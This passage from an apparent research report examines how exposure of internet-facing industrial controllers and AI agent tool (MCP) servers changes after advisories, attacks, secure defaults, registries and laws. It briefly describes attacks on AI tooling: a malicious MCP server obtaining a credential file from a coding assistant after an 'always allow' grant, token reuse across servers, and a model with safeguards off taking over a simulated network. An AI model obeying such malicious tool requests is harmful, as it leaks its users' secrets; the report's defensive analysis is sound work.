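Censys also found that the number of exposed Unitronics controllers fell by 39% in the United States and rose by 12% in Israel. The Israeli count began falling in May 2025, was lowest in August and September, and then rose to nearly 200 by mid-March. Censys notes that the drop coincided with growing concern about Iranian hacking, but does not claim that the concern caused it. Owners may have disconnected their controllers while concern was high and reconnected them once it passed, because they still needed remote access.

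Forescout counted 937 exposed Unitronics controllers in February 2024, and Censys counted 1,697 in June 2025. The two companies identified the controllers in different ways, which could account for the whole gap, so the counts don't establish that most of the owners who had taken their controllers offline later reconnected them. Censys did, however, see the count rise in the first half of 2025.

### What else could explain the falling Rockwell count

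Rockwell controllers have the longest series of counts. Forescout, using Shodan, found 7,814 exposed in March 2020 and 4,169 in June 2026, a fall of 47%, or about 10% a year. These are the highest and lowest counts in the series, so 47% is the largest decline between any two of them. By 3 August 2026, a week after the water attacks began, the count had risen to 4,407.

Most of the decline probably happened before the 2026 campaign. VPNCentral's *Nearly 3,900 US industrial devices exposed as Iranian-linked hackers target Rockwell PLCs* reports that Censys found 5,219 Rockwell hosts worldwide in April 2026. Censys found 4,148 on 30 July, fairly close to Shodan's count a few days later. If the two counts were also close in April, about 2,600 of the 3,645 controllers that had disappeared since 2020 were gone before the agencies published their advisory.

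Much of that earlier decline may have had little to do with Rockwell. Between June 2017 and January 2024, according to Forescout, the total number of exposed industrial devices fell by 47% in the United States and 45% in Canada, while it rose by 82% in Spain and 58% in Italy. Because 77% of exposed Rockwell controllers are in the United States and Canada, their number would have fallen with the rest, regardless of any warnings Rockwell's customers had received. Rockwell warned customers in September 2018 to keep controllers off the internet, but the number exposed peaked 18 months later.

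The later fall is steeper. Censys's American count dropped 24% in under four months, from 3,891 on 7 April to 2,945 on 30 July. This is consistent with the advisory having worked, but there are other explanations.

Cheek found 1,512 American controllers in a search at one moment and 2,810 over a month, because their connections were dropping out and coming back. Changing addresses cannot explain the difference, since only 28 of 2,623 identifiable devices appeared at more than one address. Cheek concludes that two snapshots are not enough to tell these gaps from repairs. But random gaps should mostly cancel out. If each of the 2,810 devices were online about half the time, chance would typically change the total by less than 2%, and Cheek saw it change by only about 1% from day to day. For gaps to explain a fall of 24%, many devices would have to go offline together, for example because a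 mobile carrier had started blocking the port.

Cheek grouped 434 American hosts by neighbouring addresses and got 285 apparent installations, one of which had 19 hosts. A contractor that secured that site would remove 19 exposures from the count, so a few decisions can look like a broad response.

Cheek found 57 hosts that were almost certainly honeypots (decoy systems), because they shared two invented serial numbers and most ran on rented cloud machines. Shutting down decoys lowers the count of exposed systems without making any plant safer.

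Attackers can take a controller offline by changing its network address, so attacks also reduce the number of exposed devices. Even if all 100 or so water systems targeted in July had gone offline this way, they would account for only about a tenth of the drop of 946.

The advisory therefore plausibly caused part of the fall between April and July, but there was no unwarned group of controllers for comparison, so the size of its effect is unknown. It did not protect the utilities attacked in late July, nearly 16 weeks after its first publication. The early version covered larger and newer Rockwell models, so a MicroLogix owner might reasonably have thought it did not apply. Rockwell Automation (2026) has since added the Micro820 and Micro850 to its own notice about the targeted controllers.

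Exposure has also fallen without any known attack. In December 2017, a researcher showed that thousands of Lantronix devices, which connect older equipment to a network, were leaking their passwords. Governments issued alerts, and the number of exposed devices began to drop. By January 2024 it was 70% below its 2017 level. The number of exposed Tridium Fox systems also fell by 70%, declining from early 2020 after an FBI alert. Shodan's data probably exaggerates the Fox decline, since the number fell by only 25% between the scans of 2016 and 2024.

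Forescout also tracked devices that run NicheStack, networking software in which it had helped find serious flaws. Their number rose by almost 50% in the year after the flaws were published, then fell below its starting point by January 2024, with no sign of attacks. Whether publicity seemed to have worked therefore depended on whether the devices were counted one year or two and a half years after publication. When delays are this long and variable, almost any decline can be matched to some recent event, whether or not that event caused it.

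The evidence suggests that a widely reported attack on one make can speed up its removal from the internet for a few months, mostly in the country where the attack happened. The effect did not spread much from Israeli owners to American ones. On 30 November 2026, four months after the attacks, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix* that hundreds of water controllers were still exposed, and that contractors may have connected many of them without the utilities realising.

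### Attacks on agent tools

Scans of MCP servers since 2025 cannot provide a similar record of attacks, because they show which tools a server offers but not who else has used them. The most serious cases in those studies, such as the retirement balance that Wiz retrieved and the customer database that Zhou and colleagues found open, show that a stranger could have taken the data, but not whether anyone did.

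Attackers could easily find targets, since anyone can use the search engines where Zhou and colleagues found their candidates. In the industrial experiments, being listed on a search engine did not by itself bring attacks. But controllers were of little use to ordinary criminals, whereas many agent tools give access to a database or a whole computer. A criminal can sell data or use a hijacked machine without knowing anything about its owner. These servers have more in common with the industrial routers that drew most of the attacks on Forescout's decoys than with a PLC in a pumping station, so attackers would probably target them sooner.

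An attacker's time is also getting cheaper. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened simulated company network for a median of $168. The model's safeguards were off, the network had no active defenders, and the model started with some extra access. At that price, an attacker can afford to examine every exposed server instead of a chosen few, which should shorten the delay between exposure and attack.

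Decoys could measure that delay, and they would work better for MCP than they did for controllers because many real MCP servers run on cloud networks, where a fake PLC looks suspicious. MCP also uses separate requests for listing tools and calling them. A visitor who only lists the tools may be a researcher, as most visitors to the 2015 decoys probably were, while one who calls a tool for running commands has gone further than Knostic or Censys did. Researchers could also plant a fake password in a decoy's data and watch for anyone trying to use it. Twenty decoys running for ten weeks would probably record at least one attack if the average server were attacked once a year, but could easily record none if it were attacked once every ten years.

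Even frequent attacks on agent tools might not push owners to act the way the Unitronics campaign did. Defaced screens and water outages are hard to overlook, and newspapers reported both. Someone who copies a customer database through an exposed tool leaves the server working normally, so an owner who doesn't keep or read its logs may never find out.

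## Changing what a product does out of the box

Warnings and attacks reach owners one at a time, and most owners do little in response. A manufacturer can protect all its future buyers at once, even those who never read the manual, by shipping a product that rejects connections from strangers by default.

Makers often ship products without security turned on. Some publish a secure version of their protocol and leave customers to install it. Others build security into the product and recommend that customers turn it on. An owner who does nothing is protected only if security is on by default. But a maker can truthfully advertise that a product supports authentication whether security is on by default, off by default, or left for the customer to install.

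### Secure protocols that owners have to adopt

Nearly every old industrial protocol now has a secure version. It usually carries the old messages inside TLS, the encryption that protects web pages, and lets each side prove its identity with a digital certificate. For *Missed Opportunities* (2022), Dahlmanns, Lohmöller and colleagues scanned the IPv4 internet for ten protocols from April to July 2021, trying both the ordinary and the encrypted version of each. They found 967,551 hosts, of which 6.5% offered encryption.

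Roughly nine tenths of those hosts used newer protocols such as MQTT, which also connects household gadgets, so the total mostly describes them. Their rate was 7.2%. Among hosts using the older industrial protocols it was 0.4%. The results for five of the ten protocols were:

| Protocol | Secure version specified | Hosts using the ordinary version | Hosts offering encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modbus | 2018 | 30,083 | 0 |
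| IEC 104 (power grids) | 2014 | 4,484 | 1 |
| Tridium Fox (buildings) | 2013 or earlier | 23,297 | 123 |
| EtherNet/IP (factory machinery) | 2015 | 1,613 | 111 |
| AMQP (messages between programs) | 2007 | 130,485 | 23,908 |

EtherNet/IP did better on encryption than the other old protocols, perhaps because one manufacturer shipped a product with encryption already on rather than because users were more careful. The 111 encrypted hosts were spread over 56 networks, but their certificates all carried the same name.

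Hosts that offered TLS did not always require a login, and 42% of them had a weakness such as outdated encryption, a certificate shared with many other devices or missing access control. TLS may well be more common on private networks than these figures suggest, because an owner who manages certificates has probably also put the equipment behind a firewall, where a scan cannot reach it.

Five years later, Umbelino still found uptake remarkably low. Industrial hardware stays in service for 20 to 30 years, and engineers are reluctant to touch a process that works. The secure version of BACnet usually needs new network hardware, and the secure version of EtherNet/IP needs controllers built for it. Someone also has to issue and renew certificates for every device, which is a lot of work for a small water utility. Installers often ignore the secure version of KNX, a lighting and heating protocol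 popular in Europe, even when the equipment supports it.

Long service life cannot fully explain why so few devices use the secure protocols. If a controller lasts 25 years, owners replace about 4% of their controllers each year. Between 2018 and 2021, they would have replaced about 3,600 of the exposed Modbus devices, or 12%. If the new ones had come with secure Modbus turned on, the 2021 scan should have found many of them, but it found none. Owners would have replaced about a third of the Fox devices over eight years, but only 0.5% of hosts offered encryption. Either the new equipment lacked the secure version or the people installing it left it off.

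OPC UA, a protocol released in 2008 that lets machines from different manufacturers exchange data, should have done better because its designers built in encryption and logins from the start. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security attested that the design was secure. In *Easing the Conscience with OPC UA*, Dahlmanns, Lohmöller and colleagues (2020) scanned the IPv4 internet every week from February to August 2020 to see how owners used the protocol. After they excluded servers that only point to other servers, 1,114 remained in the last scan.

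An OPC UA server can offer several levels of security at once, and the connecting program chooses one. Of the 1,114 servers, 270 offered no security and 280 offered only outdated cryptography. The other 564 offered an adequate level, but only 16 of them refused anything weaker. The 92% of servers that the study counted as deficiently configured therefore include many that a careful user could connect to safely. It is more worrying that 24% of the servers had no access control.

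About three quarters of OPC UA servers offered at least an authenticated connection, while no exposed Modbus device did. Building security into the product made it far more widely available. But installers still chose the minimum security a server would accept, and very few raised it. Umbelino reports that scans in 2025 still found many OPC UA servers with the security profile set to "None".

Ready-made settings can also be insecure. In the 2020 study, several hundred devices on different networks shared a single certificate, so anyone who extracted the private key from one device could impersonate the rest. The later study still found that configuration templates were a promising way to help owners. To work, a template has to create a new certificate on each device instead of copying the one it came with.

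### Databases and cloud storage

Ordinary software had the same problem before AI agents existed. Many installations of the database MongoDB used to accept connections from any address. Some of its installation packages stopped doing so in 2014, and since version 3.6, released in late 2017, every copy accepts connections only from its own machine unless the owner changes a setting. Since 2016, Redis, another database, has refused outside connections if the owner has set neither a password nor a listening address, and it returns an error message explaining why. Amazon has blocked public access to new storage folders ("buckets") by default since April 2023.

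Amazon's change left the settings on existing buckets as they were. MongoDB owners who upgraded got the new default unless their configuration file already set the database to listen on all network interfaces. Those who never upgraded kept the old default. A new default can therefore prevent new mistakes within days, but existing ones last until someone upgrades, reconfigures or retires the system.

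A falling count after such a change doesn't necessarily mean that owners have repaired exposed systems. Suppose 10,000 databases are exposed, and each year owners retire 3,000 of them and expose 3,000 new ones. If a new default prevents half of the new exposures, the count falls to 8,500 after a year without any repairs. To tell repair from replacement, a researcher also has to know which version each exposed copy runs.

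By the same arithmetic, a new default would spread much more slowly among controllers. If owners replace 4% of them a year, a perfect default introduced today would take more than 12 years to reach half. Software updates could speed this up, but fewer than a quarter of the controllers that Dodson and colleagues followed ever received one.

### Detailed rules for an optional login

MCP began with no mandatory authentication, and its maintainers have since added rules in four revisions. The rules are now long and fairly strict, but they apply only to servers whose developers choose to include a login.

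| Revision | What it added | Does a server need a login? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No mandatory authentication | No |
| March 2025 | A login framework based on OAuth 2.1 | No |
| June 2025 | Tokens tied to one server | No |
| November 2025 | A safer way for programs to identify themselves to a login service | No |
| July 2026 | Automatic registration of programs marked as outdated | No |

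The Model Context Protocol added an OAuth framework in its revision of 26 March 2025. Under this framework, a program that has logged in sends an access token, a string that proves its permission, with every request. The specification comes closer to recommending OAuth than requiring it, although Zhou and colleagues call OAuth 2.1 the mandatory framework for web logins from that date. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), part of the November revision, marks authorization as "OPTIONAL" and adds that web-based servers which support it "SHOULD" follow the rules. A server that uses a fixed secret key, or has no login at all, therefore still complies with the protocol.

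The June revision addressed a risk of connecting one AI application to many servers. Suppose someone uses a calendar server and a malicious weather server. If a token works on every server that trusts the same login service, the weather server can use the token it receives to read the calendar. The Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog for June therefore requires the client to name the server that each token is for. Each server must reject tokens issued for another server.

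In November the maintainers made dynamic client registration a fallback, preferring a published document that describes the program. Zhou and colleagues found this unsupervised sign-up flawed on almost every server whose login they tested. The July 2026 revision deprecated dynamic registration, meaning that developers should stop using it in new software. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, the revision also forbids a client from reusing credentials from one login service with another.

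These are improvements, but the deprecated method still works, and the specification keeps it for login services that do not support its replacement.

Developers also skip requirements that are mandatory. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, writes that many developers still leave out two of them, naming the server a token is for and checking on arrival that a token was meant for that server. WorkOS also confirms that authorization remained optional in the July revision. A draft of the specification that the Model Context Protocol maintainers had online in October 2026 has the same wording, so authorization may stay optional in the revision due in March 2027.

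The maintainers could require a login by default on every server reachable over a network and let developers of public services switch it off. Requiring a login on every server without exception would burden local servers, which have no network address to protect, and servers meant to give anyone public data. With the default, the developer of a weather tool would spend a minute switching the login off, and a company that forgot to protect its customer database would still have one.

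Nobody can measure how the March 2025 framework changed the number of open servers, because the first published scans came months later. By 2026 about two in five live servers had no login. Thirty per cent had adopted OAuth, a far faster uptake than any retrofitted industrial protocol achieved. MCP developers had big advantages, though, because they could change their software without replacing hardware, and many already ran web services that used OAuth.

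Version numbers don't show the effect either. Censys found 89.4% of services on the March 2025 version, probably because its scanner proposed that version. Censys called it current, although two newer versions existed by then.

If the scanner proposed the March version, the 1,034 services (8.3%) that replied with the original 2024 version probably could not use anything newer. That is too few for old software, which Wiz blamed, to be the main cause of the missing logins. Most of the open servers were probably running software that supported logins, but their developers had not used that support.

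### Listening to one machine or to all of them

Most developers use a software kit that writes the protocol's messages for them. The kit's defaults determine whether the server accepts connections only from its own machine and whether it requires credentials, both of which the specification leaves open.

Trent (2026), in *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, warns that many MCP servers ship with no login or listen on every network connection by default, but gives no counts. The closest figure is the earlier estimate that about 7% of published servers have settings in their code that would expose them to a network.

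An MCP kit that by default accepts connections only from its own machine offers the same protection as newer versions of MongoDB. It protects a developer experimenting on a laptop in a hotel or on a rented machine without a firewall. It does not protect a server meant for remote agents, because the developer has to override the setting before anyone else can connect. After that, a login is the main barrier, and if the kit leaves logins off, nothing prompts the developer to add one.

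Redis offers a better model for that situation. A kit could refuse outside connections until the developer has either set up a login or stated in the configuration that the service is public. The developer would see an error message when first trying to expose the service, rather than getting an email from a researcher months later. A hosting company could protect servers built with any kit by placing a login in front of each new server.

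Some developers would turn the check off just to make the error go away, but their configuration would record that choice. This would make it easier to tell an open weather service from an internal database that somebody forgot to lock.

### Langflow's automatic login

Langflow, the workflow builder mentioned earlier, lets people join ready-made components into "flows" and offer those flows to other AI applications as MCP tools. Its developers have replaced an insecure default with a secure one, but only after several partial fixes.

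Langflow has had a login system since version 0.5. *Sign Up and Sign In*, an old page of its documentation, also lists a setting called automatic login, which was on by default. With that setting on, anyone who opened the program in a browser became the superuser, the account with complete control, without a password. This suits a developer working alone on a laptop, but on an internet-facing server it gives strangers the same control. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) reports that the code carried a warning, which could only help people who read the code, that the setting "bypasses authentication and should only be used in development environments".

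IBM, which receives vulnerability reports about Langflow, disclosed in its *Security Bulletin* (2026) on 2 July 2026 that anyone who could reach a server with the default setting could obtain a 365-day token with full administrative access. The bulletin covered versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0, and IBM told owners to upgrade to 1.10.1.

The upgrade did not close the security hole. According to Trent, earlier fixes made the tokens expire sooner, but anonymous callers could still get them. On 28 October IBM published another bulletin, which described one flaw as "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control". That flaw affected every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. Another flaw, also in the bulletin, let strangers run their own code on the server through the MCP tool listing. IBM rated the severity of both flaws 9.8 out of 10.

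Owners who had followed the advice to switch off automatic login were not necessarily safe. *Hardcoded Langflow Default Superuser Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory on the website of the security company Horizon3.ai, describes a flaw in Langflow 1.10.1 and earlier. With automatic login on, Langflow created a superuser account with the same name and password on every copy. It was supposed to delete the account when the owner turned the setting off, but failed to do so if anyone had used automatic login before. Advice to change an unsafe default therefore protects owners only if the change undoes what the default did.

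Version 1.13.0, released on 22 October 2026, turned automatic login off. Langflow lists this as a breaking change, meaning that it can disrupt existing installations. The program now won't start until the owner chooses a superuser password, and it rejects the old standard password. Version 1.12.8 came out the same day with automatic login still on, so the secure default reached only people who moved to the new series.

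Upgrading does not make every old installation safe. Langflow's *API keys and authentication* explains that the new default has no effect if a configuration file explicitly turns automatic login on. Existing sessions and keys also remain valid after the setting is turned off. A 365-day token that a stranger obtained on 1 July 2026 could therefore work until the end of June 2027, unless the owner invalidates it another way.

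The upgrade can also lock out legitimate users. Many never knew the password to the account that owns their flows, because Langflow generated it. Anyone who upgrades without first setting a password has to turn automatic login back on temporarily to recover the account. The documentation tells them to restrict the server to trusted local access until they have finished. Some people will probably stop once they can see their flows again, and leave the server as open as it was before the upgrade.

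Two other Langflow defaults also need attention. Langflow has a separate login setting for the flows that a project offers as MCP tools, and IBM has reported that the default of "none" left projects open after an incomplete fix. Another setting controls which websites may send requests through a logged-in user's browser. IBM's July bulletin warned that this setting's permissive default could help a malicious website steal tokens, and the documentation for the new series still lists a default that allows any website.

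No published scan yet compares exposed copies before and after version 1.13.0, which is about six weeks old, but the response to an earlier flaw gives some idea of how quickly owners upgrade. Censys' *May 7 Advisory* counted 1,156 exposed copies after a 2025 fix for that flaw, which let strangers run code. Of these, 360 ran a vulnerable version, 287 ran the patched one, and 509 did not report their version. More than half of the copies with a known version were therefore still vulnerable. At least 247 of the 360 ran releases from the 1.0 or 1.1 series, so their owners had also skipped the 1.2 series, which came just before the fix.

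Those owners had a serious flaw to fix, and upgrading would not have locked them out of their accounts. Uptake of 1.13.0 may be slower because it requires more of them. But owners have since had a lot of bad news about Langflow. By the end of October 2026, the US government's catalogue of known exploited flaws included six in Langflow, and a public tool can test whether a server has the automatic login opening.

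Daily Security Review's *Langflow CVE-2026-5027* reports that Censys found about 7,000 exposed copies of Langflow in 2026. That is around six times the number in the 2025 advisory, though the two searches may have differed.

Fast growth makes a new default look more effective than it is. Suppose that all 7,000 exposed copies are open at the start and that the number of exposed copies grows by another 169% in nine months, as in Censys's earlier comparison. If every new copy requires a login and no existing owner upgrades, the share of open copies would fall from 100% to 37% (1 ÷ 2.69), but all 7,000 would still be open. The same change to industrial controllers, at 4% replacement a year, would have reached 3% of them in that time. Percentages alone would make Langflow's new default look very effective, so researchers should also publish the number of open copies and how many of them run a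 version older than 1.13.0.

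## Registries and inventories

Safer defaults do little for systems already online, because someone first has to learn that they exist and who runs them. A list can be used to show owners what they have, give researchers someone to contact, or exclude insecure products. Utilities and governments have mostly used lists to help owners find their own equipment. Directories of agent tools could exclude insecure products, but so far they rarely do.

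### Modems that nobody wrote down

The EPA (2026) recommends that water utilities keep an inventory of their equipment. Even at utilities with mature security processes, the inventory may omit the cellular modems that CISA (2026) warned about in July because no one recorded them.

Three weeks later CISA published guidance on finding exposed equipment. According to *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026), the guidance pointed operators to Shodan, Censys and CISA's own scanning service to check their address ranges from outside. This works for a controller on the utility's office connection. But a utility that has forgotten a cellular modem does not know which of the carrier's addresses to check, so the advice is least useful for the type of connection involved in most of the July attacks.

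Phone bills may be a better way for a utility to find its cellular modems than a scan. Every modem needs a paid subscription, so the accounts department could have a fuller list than the engineers. If a contractor pays for the subscription, the utility may have to ask the contractor or send someone to check the pumping stations.

### Scans for those who sign up

CISA also offers free scans of the public internet addresses of organisations that enrol. WaterISAC, which American water utilities use to share security information, says the service finds assets reachable from the internet, detects vulnerabilities, and provides a weekly report with recommended fixes.

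CISA (2025) analysed 7,791 organisations enrolled in its scanning service between August 2022 and August 2024 to see how adopting its voluntary security goals had helped. It named health care, water, communications and government as the sectors most affected. But every organisation was enrolled, so the analysis had no comparison group to show what scanning itself achieved. It also covered only a small share of the country's organisations. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, puts the number of water and wastewater systems alone at close to 170,000. If all 7,791 organisations had been water utilities, they would have made up less than 5% of that sector.

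Utilities that enrol probably differ from those that don't. Somebody at the utility has to have heard of the service, signed the forms and expected to act on the results. A town with one part-time water operator is less likely to enrol, and may well be more likely to have a forgotten modem. Low exposure among enrolled utilities would therefore not prove that the scans had reduced it.

Researchers could more fairly compare utilities that enrolled early with those that enrolled a year or two later, using old Shodan or Censys records to count what each had exposed beforehand. This would still miss most controllers on mobile networks, because the records seldom show which utility they belong to. As a cruder check, CISA could publish how many of the roughly 100 water systems targeted in July 2026 were enrolled.

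A government service also depends on its budget. Shortly before the homeland security department's funding lapsed in February 2026, The Record quoted CISA's acting head as saying, "We will not be able to do proactive vulnerability scanning." By 25 March, only about 40% of CISA's staff could work, without pay. Another acting director, Nick Andersen, wrote in a statement published with the *Testimony of Ha McNeill* (2026) that the agency had paused or cut back many of its proactive services. The Coast Guard, in the same department, had gone without funding for 85 of the previous 176 days.

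Andersen listed shared cybersecurity services among the work that continued, so the automated scans may never have stopped. If they did, the timing was bad, because the Iranian-affiliated attacks on American controllers were under way by March.

The EPA has also searched for weak systems itself. In 2025 it identified vulnerabilities at 277 water systems, worked with them on individual solutions, and reports that it eliminated 350 vulnerabilities. This approach avoids the enrolment problem and gives utilities help with repairs, but 277 is about one in 600 of the country's water and wastewater systems. The EPA's count also includes weak logins and poor access controls, so far fewer than 350 controllers may have come off the internet.

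### Finding whoever published a tool

A researcher who finds an exposed controller can often trace it only to its mobile carrier, which makes it hard to notify the owner, as Censys has described. An entry in the official MCP Registry is much easier to trace.

The registry opened as a preview in September 2025, according to Model Context Protocol (2025). It stores descriptions of servers rather than their code. An entry gives the server's name, where to download it or connect to it, and how to start it. The publisher has to prove control of the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name, so someone who finds a flaw in a listed server knows which account or domain to contact.

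*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) collected the whole registry in August 2026, when it held 21,643 servers. Nearly 80% of the entries linked to a GitHub repository. About one in seven of those repositories no longer existed at the given address, but a warning could still go to the account or domain in the server's name.

The publisher of a server is not always the person running it. In the registry, 73% of version records listed a package to download and 36% listed the address of a running server, with some listing both. A downloaded server may be running on thousands of machines whose owners do not appear in the registry, and only those owners can require a login.

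Contact details also go out of date. OX Security reviewed 15,465 listed servers and described the results in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026). About 2.3% of the servers' 5,095 different hostnames, or roughly 117, no longer led anywhere. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. The buyer would receive requests from any AI agent still set up to use the old server. If the registry name was based on the same domain, the buyer could probably also pass the ownership check.

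Another 0.45% of the hostnames, about 23, sent traffic through consumer tunnelling services, which give a program on a laptop a public web address. Among agent tools, a tunnel is the closest equivalent to an undocumented cellular modem. The public address belongs to the tunnelling company, so a scan of the employer's own addresses will not find the server. OX counted only tunnels that somebody had published in a registry, so we can infer little from its count about how many staff have opened one without telling anyone.

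### What the registries check

OX found no vetting in any of the marketplaces it studied, but it is not entirely clear which ones those were. OX's article refers to five registries, while *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) names three: the official registry, GitHub's, and the marketplace of the coding assistant Cline.

As a stated policy, the official MCP Registry leaves security scanning to the sites that host the code and to the marketplaces that copy its entries. The registry's *Moderation Policy* provides for removing illegal content, malware, spam and servers that do not work. It also states that the maintainers will not remove servers with security vulnerabilities, and that users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation". Anyone can report a bad entry, and the maintainers may then take it down.

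That division of labour leaves some problems undetected. The sites that host code can scan a package, but a missing login often results from how somebody set up the server, which a package scan cannot detect. An entry that gives only the address of a running server may have no package to scan. OX adds that a remote server can run different code from what is in its public repository, so reading the repository would not reliably show what the server does.

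Kraishan's scan of the code behind 14,353 listed servers has the same limitation. Some of the settings counted in the 6.8% exposure estimate only let any website send requests to the server, a weaker fault than accepting connections from strangers. But a scanner finds no suspicious line of code when the developer never wrote a login. The share of open servers among those running on the internet could therefore be much higher than 6.8%.

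Older servers seem more likely to have serious findings. Among servers that declared an older network transport, since replaced by Streamable HTTP, 44% had at least one serious finding, compared with 12% of those using the replacement. Only 308 servers declared the older transport, but a registry could identify them from their entries without reading any code.

The available direct test of listed servers is weak. *518 MCP Servers Scanned*, an unsigned blog article from thevibeish, covers servers from the official registry and elsewhere, scanned between December 2025 and February 2026. It found that 214 (41%) had no authentication and 156 (30%) let anyone call their tools. The article explains little of its method and wrongly dates the protocol's OAuth rules to November 2025, eight months too late. It also describes the website builder WebZum as intentionally open for good reason, but counts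 it among 32 open servers with risky tools.

The 41% nearly matches the share that Zhou and colleagues measured, but this should not count as confirmation. They found their servers through internet search engines, and there is no particular reason to expect the two populations to have the same rate.

In Kraishan's census, a server's popularity, measured in GitHub stars, was unrelated to its number of findings. The median server had one star, which is GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. The most popular tenth of servers had the lowest rate of serious findings, at 7.5%, but the second least popular tenth had the highest, at 18.6%.

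### Entries that change after listing

A check made when a server is listed would soon be out of date. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one, and found that the description, packages or address had changed in 51% of them. In 40.6% of the 8,900, the description or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same.

Many of the silent changes were probably developers tidying up an entry they had just published. Any rewritten description counts as a silent change, even a corrected typo, and nine in ten of the servers with a silent change had a rewritten description. Among servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was zero days.

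The more serious cases are the 370 servers (4.2%) that kept their name but moved their address to a different host. Kraishan thinks most were routine migrations. But a takeover would look the same in the registry, and the protocol does not notify people who already use the server. Their agents would keep sending it the same requests, perhaps with the same credentials.

Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious finding in their code. Kraishan suggests that careless development causes both. But the comparison did not adjust for the amount of code, and a scanner has more to flag in larger projects. Frequent changes may justify a closer look at a server, but they are weak evidence that it is unsafe.

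The registry also does not record each server's tool definitions. If a tool that used to read files starts deleting them, the registry's history will not show the change. Kraishan recommends recording the definitions for every version and asking users to consent again when a server moves to a new host.

An experiment by OX also supports checking servers repeatedly. Its researchers connected the coding assistant Claude Code, running an older model, to a malicious MCP server. The server asked to read a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". It then asked for a file of the kind that often holds passwords and keys, and received it without another prompt. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, replied that this was the documented behaviour. A registry that inspected a server only once would likewise be trusting its later behaviour on the basis of a single check.

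### A registry as gatekeeper

A stricter registry could list a server only if it requires a login or its publisher declares it public, a named contact answers messages, and the server passes the same test every week. Testing would be easier for the registry than for outside researchers, who hesitate to call tools on other people's servers, because publishers could agree to a harmless test call as a condition of being listed. thevibeish suggests a milder version, a label showing whether each server requires a login.

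A registry lists only the servers that people chose to publish, and the most worrying servers are usually unlisted. The official registry does not accept private servers, which Model Context Protocol defines as those accessible only to a narrow set of users. The customer database that Zhou and colleagues found open was meant for a company's own staff. Its owner would have had no reason to list it, and the registry's rules would have excluded it if access had been restricted as intended.

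Suppose 20,000 servers are live, a registry lists 5,000 of them, and two in five are open among both listed and unlisted servers. If the registry got operators to add a login to every open server it lists, 2,000 would be closed and 6,000 would remain open. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because listed servers are more likely than unlisted ones to be open on purpose.

A registry has more influence if the programs people use refuse to connect to unlisted servers. GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* (2025) describes such a setting for the Visual Studio Code editor, where a company can run its own registry and either recommend the servers in it or block all others. JFrog's *Security and Validation* describes a commercial registry that scans public MCP servers for vulnerabilities and licence problems before a project may use them. The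 registration checks it describes for a company's own remote servers cover the format of the address and headers, so they would not reveal a missing login.

These controls protect employees from bad servers, but they do not stop strangers from connecting to a company's server, because strangers use their own programs, which do not check the company's list.

Registries could still help indirectly. If staff can use an internal tool only after someone has registered it, its developer has a reason to register it, and the security team learns that the tool exists and whom to ask about it. The team can then test whether it can be reached from outside the company. Water utilities can't enforce registration this way for a contractor's modem, which works whether or not anyone records it. The approach would miss servers that people reach through other programs. It would also miss servers whose developers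 have left and whose users have moved on, unless the team keeps checking entries that have fallen out of use.

No registry has published evidence that gatekeeping reduces the number of exposed servers. The official registry has chosen not to gatekeep, and the private ones are too new or too closed for outsiders to judge. OX cites Google's Bouncer as a precedent, which from 2012 scanned Android apps for malware before users could download them. But researchers got malware past Bouncer, and it looked for malicious apps, whereas most open MCP servers come from developers who meant no harm. A company that switches on an allowlist could produce better evidence by scanning its cloud accounts for open MCP servers before the change and six months after, ideally delaying the change in one division for comparison.

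## Laws and orders that required systems to be closed

A law can require a system's owner to act even if the owner never joins a registry. Governments have imposed such requirements on equipment operators, their own agencies, manufacturers and, to a lesser extent, network providers. Very few of these rules require anyone to take a system off the internet. Most require organisations to manage their risks and keep records, which they can do without closing any system.

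### The power grid and the water supply

The North American power grid has some of the strictest rules. NERC, the grid's reliability standards body, writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which regulators can enforce with fines. The more important control systems must sit behind a defined perimeter, and outside connections may enter only through known access points. Since 2020, operators of less important sites have also had to block connections they do not need. A covered substation would break these rules if its controller accepted commands from anyone on the internet.

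No one knows how many systems the rules closed, because US regulators approved the first rules in January 2008, before Shodan existed. Umbelino calls DNP3 the backbone of North American water and electric utilities, yet it made up under 2% of the services that Durumeric and colleagues confirmed across five industrial protocols in 2024 scans. That low share could mean that the rules work, or that the grid always ran on private lines. The rules cover only the high-voltage network, not local distribution lines, water plants, factories or office buildings.

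American water utilities have lighter duties. A 2018 law requires those serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to electronic systems, and to certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they have done so, but they do not have to disconnect anything.

On 3 March 2023 the EPA told the states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of public water systems, and its checklist covered connections between control equipment and the internet. Arkansas, Iowa and Missouri went to court, arguing that the agency had created a new requirement without the proper rule-making procedure, and two associations of water utilities joined them. An appeals court suspended the requirement in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October, about six weeks before attackers defaced the controller in Aliquippa.

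The checks would probably not have protected Aliquippa. States inspect most community water systems every three years, so even if they had started immediately, they would have checked only about a quarter of the systems by late November. But they would have finished the first full round in March 2026, four months before the attacks on water systems in Minnesota and elsewhere. Inspectors would still have missed some cellular modems that the utilities had forgotten.

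### Fourteen days for federal agencies

CISA can issue binding directives to the civilian agencies of the US government. CISA (2023) announced directive 23-02 on 13 June 2023, and few official rules come closer to an order to close exposed systems. It covers management interfaces, the pages and connections through which administrators control devices such as routers and firewalls. Within 14 days of discovering one on the public internet, an agency must either remove it or put it behind separate access controls, according to a CISA press release.

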